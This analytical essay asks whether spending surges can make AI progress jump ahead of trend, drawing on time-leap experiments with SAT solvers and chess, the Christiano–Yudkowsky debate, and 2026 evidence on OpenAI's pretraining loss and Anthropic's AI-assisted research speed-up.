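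### What protein prediction was waiting for

All of OpenFold's small samples still came with modern alignments of related sequences. OpenFold used about 15 million of these alignments. The number of sequences in UniProt, the main public database, grew roughly tenfold between 2010 and 2018 as DNA sequencing became cheaper.

AlQuraishi noted that prediction methods based on these alignments did better at CASP in 2018 than in 2016, including some whose developers had not changed them, and he attributed the improvement to the extra sequences. In 2014, the same kind of method had barely helped on the hardest targets, because most of those proteins had too few known relatives. A company that spent heavily on prediction in 2005 would therefore have had enough structures but too few sequences. It could have paid for sequencing too, but at a much higher price than its competitors paid ten years later.

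The network designs came later still. Statistical methods for separating direct links between residues from indirect ones became practical around 2011. Jinbo Xu's group applied residual networks to the problem in 2016, soon after image researchers invented them. Xu and DeepMind both moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances in 2018. AlphaFold 2 relies on "attention", a way for a network to work out which parts of its input are relevant to each other. The design that made attention popular came from research on machine translation in 2017. DeepMind entered its finished system three years later, so earlier investment could have saved little time unless a quite different design would have worked as well.

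An equivalent of AlphaFold 1 might have been built sooner. Xu's distance method used largely the same network as his 2016 contact method, so he or someone else could have switched from contacts to distances up to two years earlier, with the same chips and almost the same data. According to AlQuraishi, adding Yang Zhang's folding program might have been enough to rival AlphaFold, but Xu's and Zhang's groups kept their work from each other. Doubling their budgets would not have changed that. A funder could have made a grant conditional on sharing results every few months, at very little cost, but it would have had to know which two groups to bring together.

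### Moving programs through time

All of this depends on judging what people would have done with other resources. Some researchers have tested part of the question directly by running new programs on old computers, or old programs on new ones.

The most careful of these tests concerns SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to set many true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved, out of 200.

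| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues conclude that better software mattered at least as much as better hardware. The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new software alone added 41, but together they added 138 (bottom right corner of the table), about twice the sum. Modern solvers use techniques that only help on modern machines. If AI programs are similar, a team in 2000 with a huge hardware budget and the ideas of its time would have got perhaps a fifth of the improvement. Fichte and colleagues caution that the result might differ on another set of problems, and they had to choose a set that the old machine could handle. They also had trouble finding old solvers that still worked, since some source code had disappeared when its developers retired.

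Chess gives a more optimistic result. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer, based on 10,000 simulated games that Stockfish played against slower copies of itself and older programs. The modern program's advantage was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing. The advantage was smaller on still older machines, where no program can do much. The experiment simulated slow processors but not small memories, so Stockfish might have done worse on a real machine from 1994. The neural-network program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach the same strength on a slow processor. That test covered only playing, and training such a network on a 1994 computer would have been hopeless.

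In 2021 Christiano asked for the opposite test, which would measure how much computing power an old chess program needs to match a new one. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a search of a large public rating list found no old program running on a modern machine. People update programs and hardware together, so rating lists rarely separate their effects.

These experiments use finished programs, so they don't test the main question, which is whether people would have thought of those programs. AI Impacts once proposed a test that comes closer. As Issawiki quotes it, the test would give someone modern hardware and only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks, then see how much of today's performance they can reproduce. The proposal suggests using students whose education is "incomplete in the right ways". It would be a good experiment, but such students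 are hard to find, because anyone who has heard that deep networks can play Go already knows what a team in 2005 most needed to know.

### How many years?

The estimates below assume a team of about twenty people with $10 million for computing, starting up to ten years before the actual result. They are judgments, since no formula can combine this evidence. "Moderate" confidence means there are roughly two chances in three that the true time saved lies in the range, and "low" means about one in two.

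| Result | What probably came last | Years saved | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2016 | evidence that deep networks work | 1 to 4 | moderate |
| No-limit poker, 2017 | better search methods | 2 to 6 | low |
| AlphaFold 1, 2018 | groups combining what they knew | 1 to 2 | moderate |
| StarCraft II, 2019 | affordable chips | 0 to 3 | low |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | the design of the network | 0 to 3 | low |

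Poker has the largest range because its missing ideas came from within the field. The self-play run for Pluribus cost about $144 in 2019. Epoch AI cites a long-run trend in which the computing a dollar buys on ordinary processors grew tenfold every 7.7 years. At that rate, the same run would have cost around $5,000 in 2007, when the Alberta group published the basic method. A computer with enough memory would have added to that, but money for chips was clearly not the problem for ten years. With more people, the field might have found the search methods sooner. StarCraft is nearly the reverse, since AlphaStar's final run cost about $3 million and would have cost $10 million in 2015, not counting experiments.

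There is a good case for the low end of all these ranges. Companies choose when to enter a field, and DeepMind took up Go when deep networks had just begun to look promising for it. Teams at Edinburgh, DeepMind and Facebook were working on Go networks within about six months of each other, which suggests that the problem had only just become solvable. An earlier entrant would have had worse tools, and might have failed and discouraged the next entrant.

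Earlier investment might have saved more time if it had gone to deep learning, which was itself a neglected field. Before 2012 only a few academic groups worked seriously on deep networks, with little money, and progress in both Go and protein prediction later depended on their work. The chips needed to train these networks were usable from about 2007. If a company had put twenty engineers on training large networks for images in 2008, the breakthrough of 2012 might have come two or three years sooner, and the advances in Go and protein prediction could then have come earlier too. Nobody has tested this, and a funder in 2008 would have had to choose neural networks over several approaches that most experts preferred.

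## Can a spending surge still cause a jump in frontier AI?

DeepMind could multiply the effort going into Go because so few people were working on it. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that nobody could still do this for AI as a whole. He called deep learning an "absolutely stereotypical industry" that was growing more and more predictably. Its early prototypes had surprised people, above all AlexNet, which won an image-recognition competition in 2012. By 2021 most new ideas helped about as much as making the model modestly larger, and companies were raising tens of billions of dollars. A budget the size of DeepMind's for Go would add very little to that total.

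Yudkowsky replied that he had never seen a roadmap to AI that matches people in every area. He thought Christiano was reasoning from totals such as world output, which grow smoothly because they add up many products. A single invention can be nearly useless until it is complete. He argued that having 95 percent of the technology for a self-copying artificial bacterium doesn't give you even 10 percent of the impact.

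He also doubted that investors would act early enough to smooth out progress. Share prices had just dipped over Evergrande, a troubled Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. If markets with so many traders could react late, AI companies could too. The example was weak, since prices fell only about 2 percent, but better examples have since come from the AI industry.

### The Manhattan Project

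Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aircraft, solar panels and nearly everything else, and thought Yudkowsky expected something like nuclear weapons. He first defended his view by saying that the bomb came from a country that was outspending the rest of the world on weapons and put a large part of those resources into it. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35 percent of world munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project for only a couple of percent of total munitions spending.

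The corrected figures support Yudkowsky's view. If a couple of percent of an industry's spending could produce the bomb, an industry's size offers little protection against jumps. The increase in funding for a single approach matters more. Christiano's argument therefore works for AI only if companies already fund every promising approach heavily. But the bomb also depended on new physics, which money alone could not have supplied.

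Yudkowsky complained that someone can always find a graph on which the nuclear bomb looks ordinary, such as destruction per dollar of the industry's spending. But he said he would worry much less about AI if he expected it to resemble coal or nuclear weapons. His forecast relied on AI being different, and Christiano objected that Yudkowsky offered no short-term predictions that could test this.

### What a surge is worth

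Suppose the largest training run costs $S$ dollars, and this cost normally grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If someone suddenly spends $k$ times as much, ordinary growth would have taken $t$ years to reach the same level, where $Sg^t = kS$. So the surge puts spending

$$t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years ahead of trend. If spending normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold surge is worth 2.5 years. A hundredfold surge costs ten times as much again but only doubles the lead.

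Using data up to mid-2022, Epoch AI found that the cost of final training runs grew about 3.1-fold a year across 124 systems. Among 25 unusually large systems since late 2015, it grew only about 1.6-fold a year.

| Normal growth per year | 5-fold surge | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (large systems) | 3.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
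| 3.1-fold (all systems) | 1.4 years | 2 years | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |

The 1.6-fold rate is the less reliable of the two. Epoch AI points out that two versions of AlphaGo were so expensive for their time that later systems look less extreme by comparison. DeepMind's surge in spending on Go therefore flattened the measured trend for all large systems. The 3.1-fold rate has a narrower range of error, which puts a tenfold surge in spending between 1.8 and 2.7 years ahead of the trend.

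The lead in capability would usually be smaller than the lead in spending, because AI also improves for other reasons. If better algorithms and cheaper chips together triple what each dollar achieves every year, the normal growth rate in the formula becomes 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, and a tenfold surge gives a lead of only about 1.1 years. But a surge may also increase the benefit of some better algorithms. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, came from innovations that save more as computing grows.

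### GPT-3 and the argument over what counts

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, a little over a year after GPT-2. Christiano estimated that spending rose about a hundredfold between the two. At the normal growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that increase would have taken five years, so spending was almost four years ahead of trend.

But the largest language model before GPT-3 was one from Microsoft, not GPT-2. Microsoft announced it in February 2020 with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and GPT-3 followed about four months later with 175 billion. The largest models had grown about 50-fold between Google's BERT in late 2018 and Microsoft's model. At that pace, the tenfold increase to GPT-3 would have taken about nine months, so GPT-3 was only about five months ahead of the trend.

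Participants in an online forum disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity. One called it an almost central example of continuous progress, since OpenAI had noticed that models improved predictably with size and had bet, correctly, that this would continue. Another answered that what mattered was how far and how quickly GPT-3 had beaten the previous best score, not OpenAI's reasons for building it. He added that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still jump in reasoning or writing code. The first participant accepted that a sudden investment can cause a jump, but wanted to keep such jumps separate from technological ones, because people can judge how likely a spending surge is by looking at budgets.

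AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a jump by comparing an advance only with past progress, whatever its cause, so jumps caused by spending count. Separating these from jumps caused by new ideas is still useful for forecasting, because budgets put a rough upper limit on what spending alone can cause, and there is no such limit for a new idea.

### A national AI project

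The same forum participant estimated that a five-year AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost the United States about $1 trillion, at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. He estimated that this 10,000-fold increase in spending would put AI progress slightly under four years ahead of trend, too little to be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

That seems too low, because he used a trend in computing instead of money. OpenAI had found that the computing used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly elevenfold a year, and companies could not have raised their spending fast enough to sustain that for long. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the same surge equals ten years of growth, which just meets the threshold for a moderate discontinuity. However, he compared the cost of a whole national project with the costs of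 much smaller projects, which may not have covered the same things. If only a tenth of the trillion dollars went into the final run, and the $100 million was also for a final run, the lead falls to 7.5 years.

A government could gain less from a spending surge today because private spending has grown. Epoch AI treats $233 billion, about 1 percent of American output in 2021, as an important threshold for spending on a single training run. In 2023, its best guess was that the largest run of 2025 would cost $380 million. Raising that to $233 billion would be a 613-fold increase, equal to seven years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run now costs $3 billion, spending $233 billion would put a government less than five years ahead of that trend.

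### Reinforcement learning since 2024

After pretraining a model, laboratories use *reinforcement learning* to improve it on tasks such as mathematics and programming by rewarding answers that work. They spent relatively little on this until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering, showed that spending much more was worthwhile.

Suppose a laboratory spends 1 percent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, then increases its reinforcement learning spending until the two are equal. That spending has grown a hundredfold, which would take five years at 2.5-fold growth a year. The laboratory's total training spending has only about doubled, which would take nine months at the same rate. A huge surge in spending on one method can therefore be small for the industry as a whole. The surge also has a natural end, because spending on reinforcement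 learning can't outgrow the rest of the budget forever. In 2025, some outsiders thought xAI's Grok 4 had almost reached that point.

AI Impacts argued that extra hardware was unlikely to cause a jump, since companies would already be using large amounts of it if it brought outsized gains. The one exception it allowed was when the opportunity to gain from more hardware appears suddenly. Reasoning models look like that exception, because a new method gave companies something worthwhile to spend on.

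The gains were large but uneven. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that were about equally good after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to heavier reinforcement learning and to models using more computing when they answer. One of its four measures, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training had not focused on that kind of task.

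Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, thinks this acceleration may be temporary because labs were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. He also notes that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with their code. The first speed-up is therefore good evidence that a spending surge can still matter in a well-funded field, but it does little to show that AI was already speeding up research.

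### OpenAI's pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of words and fragments predicted. A lower loss is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's abilities draw on this one process of learning to predict.

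Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of models released since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Six months at the new rate would equal three and a half years of progress at the old one, putting OpenAI about three years ahead of trend.

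However, the old rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. A recovery looks like a larger jump when measured against this slow period than it would against a longer, faster trend.

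gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require any help from AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years. It then fixed the problem, applied the improvements it had been saving up, and trained larger models on computing power it already had. This fits the timing well, but it relies on public remarks and guesses about OpenAI's training schedule.

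If gw is right, one of the world's richest laboratories had a backlog. Christiano's mechanism would then explain the jump, but his conclusion about crowded fields would need a qualification, because a crowded industry can still contain a company that has fallen behind on something important.

The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. OpenAI's test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two general capability indexes show no matching break. To explain this, the evaluation group METR has hypothesised that models differ in how well they use long answers. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.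 A laboratory could greatly improve its pretraining without a similar improvement in what its finished models can do.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic offers the best evidence that AI-assisted research is a separate cause of faster progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining its internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

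Outsiders can't check that 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

Doubling overall progress takes more than a doubling in research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software supplied a share $s$ of earlier progress, and training computing keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by a factor of

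$$m = 1+\frac{1}{s}$$

for the total to double. That is 3 if software supplied half of the progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. But researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase roughly four- to ninefold. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold, because the easier improvements get used up first. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

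Figures like these would undermine Christiano's argument, which is based on the size of the industry. Nobody can hire ten times as many leading AI researchers in a year, but AI may have given one laboratory about that much extra labour, or more. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up this much.

Some of the credit may belong to spending after all. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

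$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{research computing}^{0.45}$$

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, the company has a strong reason to give them three times as much computing to test their ideas. The rate of progress then triples, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes about 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to extra research computing. METR's finding about training computing doesn't settle how much research computing contributes, because computing for experiments is a separate use.

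Tadepalli's correction assumes that Anthropic could get that much more research computing, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. AI's share is probably between his figure and METR's. The effects of AI and the extra computing are also hard to separate in principle, since Anthropic bought the computing because AI had made it more useful.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore reflect the same surge in reinforcement learning, about a year later. That would fit the smaller speed-up METR found across all companies, and METR itself thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

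Mythos, Anthropic's largest model, cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A fivefold surge in spending would equal 1.8 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies to the stronger claim that there was only a jump by pointing to newer internal models that continued to improve faster than the old trend.

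Progress over the next year or two should help distinguish these explanations. If the faster pace comes from a one-time surge in model size or reinforcement learning, it should fade as that item's share of the budget levels off. It should continue or increase as the models improve, even without faster growth in spending, if the main cause is AI's help with research.

### What limits a surge now

A company with unlimited money could not buy ten times as many working chips next year, because chip factories, data centres and power lines take years to build. A government could outbid companies for the existing supply but could not expand it much faster.

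Money also limits a surge. If the largest training run costs $3 billion, a tenfold surge costs $30 billion. A company that cannot pay for that from revenue depends on investors, who are less likely to fund it after a fall in AI shares.

A company can therefore surge fastest by reassigning chips it already owns. If it normally uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run, it could increase that run tenfold by using all of them. It would have to stop serving customers and running other experiments, so it could not do this for long. Smaller shifts are much easier, and both reinforcement learning and OpenAI's return to pretraining probably involved some.

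Some parts of AI, such as data, may still be underfunded, though outsiders can't see AI companies' budgets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of each year's public data with each year's model designs, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This suggests that work on data has been especially valuable, but it doesn't show that companies spend too little on it. The result also may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

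A spending surge is more likely to cause a jump on tasks that recent training has mostly ignored. Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up when the other measures did, so a laboratory that trained for such tests might produce a sudden gain. The same may be true of work without clear right answers, but reinforcement learning is harder to apply there because the results are hard to score, and money would help only after someone found a reliable way to score them.
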